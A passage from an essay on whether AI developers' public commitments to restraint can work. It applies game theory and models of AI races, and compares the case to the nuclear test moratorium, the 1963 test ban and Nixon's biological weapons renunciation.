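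The same penalty also makes her restrain herself in the prisoner's dilemma, but there the rival's best reply is to race, which gives the rival 5 and her 0. A unilateral commitment can therefore be the best move in one game and the worst in the other, and the rival's behaviour beforehand may look the same to an outsider in both.

Sinking costs has a different weakness, which is that a dishonest company would make any up-front payment that an honest one would. If the other side believes the company and holds back, an honest company with assurance-game payoffs gains 3 points, because it gets 4 instead of 1. A dishonest company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs gains 4, because it can race alone. The payment is informative only if it does more harm to a company that plans to race than to one that doesn't. Leasing spare computing power to hospitals for two years would meet this condition, since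 a racer would need that power for training.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost. Speakers pay installment costs later, whether or not they keep the promise, as with the upkeep of a military base abroad. They pay reducible costs at the start but can recover them by following through. In experiments with 1,707 American adults, Quek described one country threatening another over territory and varied what the threat cost. For three of the four kinds, a costly threat was more believable than a free one only when the cost was high. Reducible costs helped even when low. The participants were members of the public judging an imaginary dispute, so the finding is at most a warning that small gestures may not persuade anyone.

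A 2023 report by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies all four kinds to AI. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test models, and its examples of installment costs include continuing verification and keeping account of the chips in data centres. A public commitment ties a company's hands only if someone notices a breach and penalises the company. Many leaders also prefer to avoid binding promises, which may force them to do something foolish if circumstances change.

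### Focal points and cascades

Companies that are all willing to hold back still have to settle on exactly what to do. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers are focal points, options that people choose because they expect others to choose them too.

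A public statement can create a focal point even if the speaker has no power. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams describes a bystander who steps into a busy junction and starts directing traffic. Drivers obey because they expect the cross traffic to obey too, and anyone who ignores the signals risks a crash. McAdams argues that some laws work this way even when nobody enforces them. The argument does not extend to a prisoner's dilemma, where each driver would do better to ignore the signals whatever the others did.

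"Developers should hold dangerous models back" is too vague to serve as a focal point, since each company could define "dangerous" to suit itself. Companies could converge on a more specific rule, such as "Developers should hold a model back until an outside laboratory finds that it gives novices no more help with weapons than a search engine does", though they may still disagree about the test. The background paper for Schelling's 2005 Nobel Prize recalls his example of two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Both drivers prefer any arrangement to a collision, but each wants the other to reverse. A company that proposes a rule early may get one that suits it, so its rivals have reason to check whether the rule is also a good one.

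This also matters for weaker endorsements. If the company head calls only for publication of test results because she expects nothing better, publication may become all that everyone expects of everyone else, which would make her forecast partly self-fulfilling.

A public endorsement can also influence other companies by adding to the number that have visibly joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) analyses this kind of process, using the example of a riot in which each person joins once enough others have. Suppose that five developers will adopt a safety rule once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have, respectively. The first adopts it at once, which meets the second's threshold, and so on until all five have adopted it. If the second developer's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still adopt the rule, but nobody else would, because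 the other four would all be waiting for at least two adopters.

In the second group, four of the five developers refuse, but one more recruit would bring in all the rest. An observer who saw only the refusals might conclude that the industry was hostile to the rule. A forecast of widespread refusal can therefore be accurate and still be a poor reason for silence. If the company head is the second developer, she could start the cascade by joining when one fewer developer has signed than she would like. She could also propose that the rule take effect only once all five have signed, which all of them could accept because none needs more than four others.

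Requiring all five developers to sign before the commitment binds any of them would be a mistake if one would never sign. Suppose the other four would join once 0, 1, 2 and 3 others had joined, respectively. All four would join on their own, but the requirement would leave none of them bound. So a forecast of non-compliance matters to the wording of a conditional commitment, even where it is no reason to drop the endorsement.

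### Conditional promises that others can check

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each company because its rival's choice does not depend on its own. A conditional commitment links the two choices. Suppose both companies authorize an outside body to block each one's releases for as long as it can confirm that the other is also holding back. Neither can then race while the other restrains itself. Each company chooses between signing, which gives both a payoff of 4, and refusing, which gives both 1.

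Without such a body, repeated choices can partly replace it. Suppose the companies play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each promises to restrain itself until it discovers that the other has raced, and to race from then on. The threat is believable because a company in this game would want to race anyway. A cheat gets 5 a month instead of 4 until the other company finds out, and 1 a month instead of 4 afterwards. If every month of the race counts equally, a company can't expect to gain by cheating when there is at least a one-in-four chance that the race will still be going on when the cheating is discovered.

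If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, a company gains from cheating only if it can hide it for more than 13 months. If the chance is 30 per cent, hiding it for four months is enough. Verification is therefore more useful when it is quick, and most useful when the race may end soon. The arrangement also has a downside for everyone else, because it punishes one company for racing by having both companies race.

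### When speaking up does harm

Whether a company's restraint is worth much on its own depends on how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On a low island where each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch decides whether everyone floods, so the wall is a weakest-link good. With an additive good, such as cleaner air, the total matters. With a best-shot good, such as a cure that anyone can copy, only the best effort matters. Suppose three developers put 2, 5 and 8 units of effort into safety, and the company head raises hers from 5 to 9:

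| Type of good | Level before | Level after | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2 | 2 | Keeping a dangerous ability away from attackers |
| Additive | 15 | 19 | Reducing the total number of accidents |
| Best-shot | 8 | 9 | Inventing a safeguard and publishing it |

For a best-shot good, her rivals' inaction is no reason to do less. For a weakest-link good, her extra effort is wasted until the least careful developer improves, so she would do better to spend it on helping or pressuring that developer. Her opening figures are close to this case, since the risk falls by only one point if she alone holds back. Encouragingly, a company that neglects its part in a weakest-link good also lowers its own protection. Reassurance may therefore be enough for a company that neglects its part only because it expects others to do the same, but agreement among the others won't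 help if the company doesn't care.

Restraint does harm, rather than just wasting effort, when it lets a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if the company head's careful company leads the field and 15 per cent if a careless rival does. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 10 per cent. If she holds back and her chance of leading drops to 20 per cent, the risk rises to 13 per cent. A general call for restraint can have the same effect, even if it comes from a professor with no company, because conscientious developers are the most likely to listen. But the argument deserves some suspicion, since every developer can claim to be the careful one.

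False reassurance is a separate danger. Suppose a rival's promise raises her estimate of the chance that it will restrain itself from 40 to 60 per cent, when the true chance is still 40. She holds back and gets 1.6 on average, when racing would have given her 1.8. Legislators can make a more serious version of this mistake if they drop a bill because the companies have promised to behave. An endorsement carries less of this risk than a commitment, because saying that all should do something is not a prediction that anyone will.

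Broken promises also make later ones less persuasive. In the earlier example, a promise was just persuasive enough when racers made it two-thirds as often as restrainers. If a few public failures lead listeners to think that racers make it 90 per cent as often, the same promise raises their estimate that the speaker is a restrainer only from 40 to 43 per cent, and racing remains the better choice. An honest company then can't reassure its rivals, because other companies broke their promises.

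### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, showed how the value of winning an AI race can lead developers to neglect safety. Economists have since built more detailed models of these races. Few of the newer models include public statements, but they help to show when a statement could change what developers do.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after several company heads had called for slower development, models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their AI. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap.

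The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no agreement to pace can last. When it is high, racing regardless of the other firm is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, racing and pacing are both stable. Both firms would prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down loses if its rival races regardless. In one of the paper's examples, a leader earns 0.3396 by pausing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by continuing to race. A public endorsement could matter most in this middle range, because what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.

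Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's progress only when new models reach the market. In part of the range where pacing can last, it now lasts only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the others respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators watch their internal research. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits, so a danger that counts as low in the model could still be intolerable to everyone else.

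Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by acting alone. In the model, three equal labs choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but reaching more capable AI earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. When all three race, each devotes 50 per cent of its computing power to this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common rule that served their joint interest would cut the research almost to nothing and the risk to 6 per cent. If only one lab follows that rule, its rivals each still devote 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

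That is better than the company head's figures, in which acting alone achieves a ninth of the possible reduction. But Gan adds up the danger from three equally careful labs, so the model leaves out the possibility that a lone pause lets someone more reckless take the lead. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the numbers as illustrations. In the model, after a small act of restraint by one of three labs, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake anyway, and speed up if it is worth less.

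Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which companies keep to a safe pace without government intervention. Much of the disagreement comes from what companies can do after one of them cheats. In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share for the whole period, so none can punish cheating by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's, companies watch one another and can respond at any time. Real companies are somewhere in between, and better verification would move them closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

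Other models differ in who bears the risk. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development moves a company forward by 1.5 steps a round and safe development by 1. Unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, but it adds to that company's own chance of losing everything at the end. A company may therefore choose safety to protect itself, whatever its rivals say. The company head's problem is harder, since her AI model mostly endangers outsiders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the danger as shared, but it assumes two identical players whose safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever they spend on it. It therefore leaves out the effect of spending more on safety research, which is one of the main things a safety-minded developer might promise to do.

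*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2022) models developers who can either sign an agreement to work safely or go their own way. Only those who sign and then break the agreement face a penalty. This arrangement led to good outcomes across the short races studied, while punishing all risky development sometimes suppressed innovation that would have benefited society. The result depends on other developers or a public institution being able to detect broken promises and willing to punish them.

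## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 and the 1963 test ban

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed agreement, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy made a narrower pledge, covering only tests in the atmosphere, and eight weeks later the three governments signed a test ban treaty. Throughout, each side expected the other to stall or cheat, and both knew that France and China might stay out.

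### The halt of 1958

The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping on its own, which put Washington under pressure. Time's *The Atom Tumult Fallout* reported that autumn that some Western observers thought the Soviet Union never meant to stop for good. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to discuss whether a ban could be checked. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

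On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Any extension would depend on a working inspection system and progress in other arms control. The talks were to open on 31 October, and all three countries hurried through more tests before then.

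The Soviet Union was still testing in early November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, Eisenhower announced that this freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would still refrain from testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped. If Eisenhower had applied his condition strictly, the moratorium might have ended in its second week.

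American officials privately doubted that the Soviet Union would ever accept a real agreement, and they valued the moratorium partly as propaganda. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to propose only a ban on atmospheric tests, with underground tests allowed until the two sides had agreed on how to check them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles refused in January 1959. He argued that even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept American terms for a complete ban, retreating from it would let the Soviet Union break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. Dulles therefore did not treat an expected refusal as a reason to endorse something weaker. Eisenhower nevertheless offered something close to McCone's plan that April, and the Soviet Union rejected it, saying it wanted a complete ban.

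### How the halt ended

The commitments soon became looser. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test "if the Western Powers do not resume", as N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported. As Eisenhower's moratorium neared its end, Dulles's successor, Christian Herter, privately suggested treating it as continuing from week to week, according to a State Department *Memorandum of Meeting*. On 29 December, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" from the new year and promised only to announce any tests in advance. The United States still did not resume testing, though it was no longer committed to refrain.

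France had never joined the moratorium and began testing in the Sahara in 1960. That spring, the negotiators in Geneva came close to a deal that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which the three countries would have suspended voluntarily. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the chance of an agreement at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

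On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. It blamed NATO, West Germany and France's four Sahara tests, according to Time's *Russia*. The White House (1961) called the Berlin crisis a "pretext". The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in two months, mostly in the atmosphere. Kennedy authorized underground tests on 5 September, but American atmospheric tests did not begin until the following April. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

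Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking the moratorium, but it had promised to refrain from testing only if "the Western Powers" did too, and France, a Western power, had tested. This excuse is weak, because the Soviet Union waited more than a year after France's first test before resuming its own. Still, a promise that named the United States and Britain instead of "the Western Powers" would have ruled the excuse out.

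### What Kennedy pledged in 1963

Kennedy said in a televised address on 2 March 1962, which the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), that the United States had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Some people had suggested another halt during which the United States would stay permanently ready to test. Kennedy replied that the government had explored this and found it impossible, because top scientists would not concentrate for years on an experiment that might never take place.

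Kennedy avoided most of these problems in his *American University Commencement* address of 10 June 1963, where he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Another surprise Soviet test would therefore release the United States from its pledge at once. This mattered at home, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to test "in all environments".

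The pledge was also easy to reverse, because underground testing could continue, giving the laboratories real work and keeping their staff in practice. The country gave up little in the short run, since it had completed a large atmospheric series the year before. Compliance was easy to monitor because atmospheric explosions release radioactive debris that other countries can detect from outside the tester's territory.

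Underground tests were much harder to check, since a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. In his *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962), Kennedy insisted on a limited number of on-site inspections to tell the two apart. The United States first wanted about 20 a year and later considered 8 to 10 enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than 2 or 3. He regarded inspectors as spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

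The Americans argued for more inspections partly because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, each of which might have been a hidden test. Soviet negotiators correctly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which let the three governments ban the explosions they already knew how to detect.

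Kennedy called his pledge "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" and announced that the three leaders had agreed to hold talks in Moscow on a comprehensive ban. He therefore kept endorsing his first choice while committing the country to something weaker. On 25 July the negotiators settled for the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Their governments signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, after the Joint Chiefs accepted it on conditions that included further testing and better monitoring.

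Exempting underground tests made the treaty possible but limited what it achieved. Underground testing became routine, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to keep developing weapons.

### Did the pledge produce the treaty?

In October 1961, while the Soviet Union was still testing, the psychologist Charles Osgood told a meeting at Harvard about a way out of arms races. He said rivals already copied each other's hostile moves, so they might copy peaceful ones. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he wanted each initiative to offer "a template for equivalent activities on the other side".

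Osgood's scheme, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, starts with a small conciliatory step. If the rival responds with a comparable one, the first country takes a bigger step, and so on. If the rival does nothing, the first country can reverse its step with little loss of security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. In an assurance game, small steps let each side become more confident that the other will show restraint, while risking little. They are less promising in a prisoner's dilemma, where a rival can accept every concession and keep racing. Osgood seems to have become more worried about this. Bidgood notes that a 1980 version of the scheme emphasized protecting the country that moves first much more.

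The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a test of such ideas in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). After Kennedy's pledge, the Soviet Union refrained from atmospheric tests too. The two sides then made parallel cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for bombs. They did not negotiate these steps in detail or verify them, according to Russia Matters, and Khrushchev called the approach "a policy of reciprocal example". Etzioni thought the thaw stalled in the autumn partly because West Germany and other allies objected and an American election was approaching, which would mean that the experiment was still working when it stopped.

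The rival explanation is that both governments already wanted a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to nuclear war. Soon afterwards, months before the speech, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all", according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). Both governments also feared the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was most worried about China getting them, and the Soviet Union about West Germany. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator in Moscow, thought Khrushchev also wanted to use a treaty to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling.

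The order of events supports this explanation. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in the same speech as the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused them. The United States had proposed similar limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. When Kennedy proposed one in September 1961, Khrushchev rejected it within days and demanded a German peace treaty, according to Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The terms accepted in 1963 were much the same, so changed circumstances probably explain most of the difference in outcome.

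The speech may still have helped. Khrushchev had dismissed a limited ban until late that spring, and he called Kennedy's speech the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". But Kennedy spent much of it asking Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev may have cared more about that than about the pledge. It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union gave up anything in response, because it had just completed a large series of tests of its own. The pledge probably made an agreement that both sides wanted somewhat easier to reach. That is weaker support for GRIT than Etzioni's title suggests, and it does not show that small steps would work on a rival that preferred to race. Bidgood also cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that rivals who cooperate on small matters will still cooperate when the stakes are higher and cheating is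 more tempting.

### Two lessons from 1961

Kennedy concluded from the failed moratorium that informal restraint leaves a country open to surprise, and there was good evidence for this. *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records an American official's estimate that the Soviet Union had been designing the weapons since 1958 and preparing the logistics of its tests since the spring of 1961. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States needed almost eight months to begin its own atmospheric tests.

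A treaty would not have solved this problem, because it would not have prevented secret preparations for another Soviet series, a fact the same record describes as "most worrisome". The moratorium's main weakness was that the United States could not respond quickly when it ended, and continued underground testing reduced that weakness after 1963. The surprise was less damaging than it looked. Kennedy told the public that the Soviet tests had not in themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, though he feared that another series might.

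Even a moratorium that is later broken can make a treaty easier to reach. Eisenhower had offered the moratorium to help the negotiations, and over the next three years diplomats held 353 sessions in Geneva. They failed to agree, but they learned which issues divided them and developed the limited ban as an alternative. The moratorium also gave people a standard for judging the resumption of testing. Time reported protests in Tokyo and London, and a Nigerian trade union leader who had campaigned against the French tests now criticized the Soviet Union too.

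But the Soviet breach also made Kennedy refuse another moratorium of the same kind, and the tests of 1961 and 1962 may have made a treaty easier by giving both sides data they wanted before they stopped. The hopeful lesson is therefore better supported by the negotiations than by the moratorium itself. The breach at least did not end the search for an agreement, and negotiators learned from the failed moratorium what a more durable agreement would need.

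### The countries that stayed out

American officials thought a treaty worthwhile even without Chinese or French cooperation. In October 1962 a senior CIA official predicted that China would continue its nuclear programme and that the Soviet Union was unlikely to gain enough influence to stop it. Some of Kennedy's advisers also doubted that an atmospheric ban would stop other countries from acquiring the bomb, since they could test underground, but thought the ban "worth a try".

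China and France refused to sign, calling the treaty superpower hypocrisy. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50 in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s. Even so, 108 countries signed in the years after 1963, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped atmospheric testing.

France and China's refusal to join mattered more for some of the treaty's aims than for others. Each test avoided meant less fallout, so stopping the countries that had tested most was valuable even while others continued. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons required would-be nuclear powers to comply, and the treaty did not stop China from developing them. The wording of the commitment also mattered, because Kennedy had pledged not to test in the atmosphere as long as "other states" did not, and China's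 first test would have ended that pledge. By then the treaty had replaced it, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept to the treaty despite the Chinese and French tests.

### Nuclear testing in 2026

A treaty banning all nuclear explosions has been open for signature since 1996, and the major nuclear powers have not openly tested since the 1990s. The treaty has 188 signatories, but it is not formally in force because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States, have not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. The American accusations include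 a very small Chinese explosion in June 2020, but the monitoring data are inconclusive, and the treaty's short-notice inspections are unavailable until it enters into force. The Trump administration has sought reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). In September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency set off a non-nuclear explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). The Arms Control Association says no state is openly violating the ban, but warns that if the United States resumed testing, others would probably follow.

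## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet breach

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His promise, unlike Kennedy's pledge on atmospheric tests, did not depend on what other countries did. He had no reliable way of finding out what the Soviet Union was doing. Less than three years later the Soviet government signed a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

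### What Nixon gave up and why

Nixon's *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) renounced every method of biological warfare and limited American research to defensive work such as immunization. He asked the Defense Department for plans to dispose of existing stocks and supported the aims of a British draft treaty. He also addressed the possibility that other countries would cheat, saying that the decision would not expose the United States to surprise "by an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints" and that intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

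The announcement left open what to do about toxins, which are poisons made by living things. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes a stockpile that included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin meant to incapacitate people. Nixon ended the toxin programme too in February 1970.

Officials had concluded that the weapons were of little use. In October 1969 National Security Council staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine. Retaliation in kind would come too late, because recognizing an attack would take time and a counterattack would take more time to make anyone ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological weapons redundant.

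*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints the minutes of the meeting at which Nixon and his advisers discussed whether to keep biological weapons. General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for keeping them. He said that they cost only about $7 million a year, that it was difficult to verify what enemies had, and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but would take two to three years to reopen if it closed. But Wheeler also said that the United States would have to answer a biological attack with massive conventional or nuclear force, and that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Every other agency favoured purely defensive research.

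A further motive may have been fear that the weapons would spread. The staff summary noted that they were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial nation could make them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that planners worried about hostile poorer countries acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". If this account is right, Nixon was trying to persuade other governments that the weapons were not worth having, which was misleading because secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. The evidence for this motive is more indirect, since Nixon's advisers mostly discussed the weapons' military value.

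Nixon also gained politically. The Vietnam War had intensified criticism of the American programme. Wampler reports that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tell White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

### A treaty without inspectors

One well-documented effect of the decision was that the United States could support the British draft. Kissinger had advised Nixon that unless the United States limited itself to defensive research, it would have to oppose the draft or seek major changes.

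The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but changed its position in 1971. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* explains that the convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring the weapons. It does not ban research, and it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

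Leitenberg writes that the British draft provided for on-site verification until the two superpowers removed it. But Kissinger's 1969 memorandum describes a draft that already lacked on-site verification and relied on UN investigations of suspected violations.

American officials had little confidence that they could detect cheating. At the November meeting Philip Farley, of the government's arms control agency, said that an inspection scheme would be difficult to devise. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had planned to tell the meeting that knowledge of the Soviet programme was "very limited". Some officials worried that being associated with an unverifiable ban would weaken the American case for verification in other treaties. But they did not think that the United States would need biological weapons of its own if the Soviet Union kept some.

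### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to start a second generation of the programme, based on genetic engineering, between 1969 and 1971. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the convention.

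Much of the work took place in a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. Biopreparat and facilities under the ministries of defence, health and agriculture formed a network of 40 to 50 sites. At least seven or eight plants stood in reserve for wartime, and together they could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The United States had held a little over 200 pounds of anthrax when Nixon ended its programme. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and delivery systems, although its stocks still consisted of genetically unmodified strains.

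In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had given Kissinger studies on the weapons' risks and limited usefulness, once thought this explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that went to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. The team reported in 1994 that at least 66 people had died. American restraint could not have protected them, because containing dangerous microbes is a weakest-link good, meaning that safety depends on the least careful party.

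Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected, the first of whom reached Britain in October 1989. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quotes their judgement that American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to end the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed.

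In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that an offensive biological weapons programme had broken the convention and had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it. After further defections, the United States and Britain said that it was still running in September. Russia then agreed to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, but talks about the details failed. Its three main military sites remain closed to outsiders, and Russian officials again deny that the offensive programme existed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Carus, 2014) calls the breach possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War.

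These revelations strengthened the case for inspections, and during the 1990s the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add them. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected it. The administration doubted that the protocol would make compliance verifiable, and feared that it would hamper defensive research and expose companies' confidential information. If the administration was right on both points, honest members would have borne most of the burden while careful cheats escaped detection. The negotiations collapsed, leaving the convention without inspections.

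In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification, but they had not agreed on new measures by the end of 2024. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system to verify compliance.

### Did the renunciation help the cheat?

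One criticism of Nixon is that he gave Americans false reassurance and let the Soviet Union get ahead. The reassurance was false in one respect, because he had promised that intelligence agencies would keep watch, but they missed most of what happened over the next twenty years. Some Soviet research aimed to make microbes resistant to antibiotics and harder for doctors to identify, so American defences may have been weaker than officials thought.

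The Soviet breach does not show that the United States should have kept its own weapons. The United States knew very little about the Soviet programme while it had them, and having them did not lead the Soviet Union to stop. By Leitenberg's account, a continuing American programme might even have helped Soviet scientists, since virtually every line of their research after 1972 followed one already visible in American work before 1969. It is also unclear what military advantage the Soviet Union gained. The delivery systems that Leitenberg describes could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska. They threatened NATO forces in Europe, but NATO could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The breach is a stronger criticism of poor intelligence and a treaty without inspections than of the decision to give up the weapons.

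Soviet leaders may instead have thought they were keeping up with an American programme that had never ended. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes their suggestion that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

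There was also some real American non-compliance. A Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. They came too late to explain the 1971 decision, but they may have made continuing the programme easier to justify.

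American deception may have strengthened the case for expanding the Soviet programme, but the evidence does not show that it caused the expansion. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they reveal little about what leaders believed in 1971. Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to expand its own. Zilinskas points to perceived threats from abroad, the way the Soviet system approved new weapons, and biologists who used military interest to get support for genetic engineering, a field in which their country lagged.

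If Soviet leaders believed the false messages, the two countries may have been in something like an assurance game, and a more credible American promise might have changed the outcome. It would have made no difference if Soviet leaders would have expanded the programme anyway. Even without the deception, the renunciation was weak evidence of good faith, because American generals barely wanted the weapons. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had warned that years of unclear American policy had created a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity", and recommended publicising the decision widely.

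### Did the ban restrain other countries?

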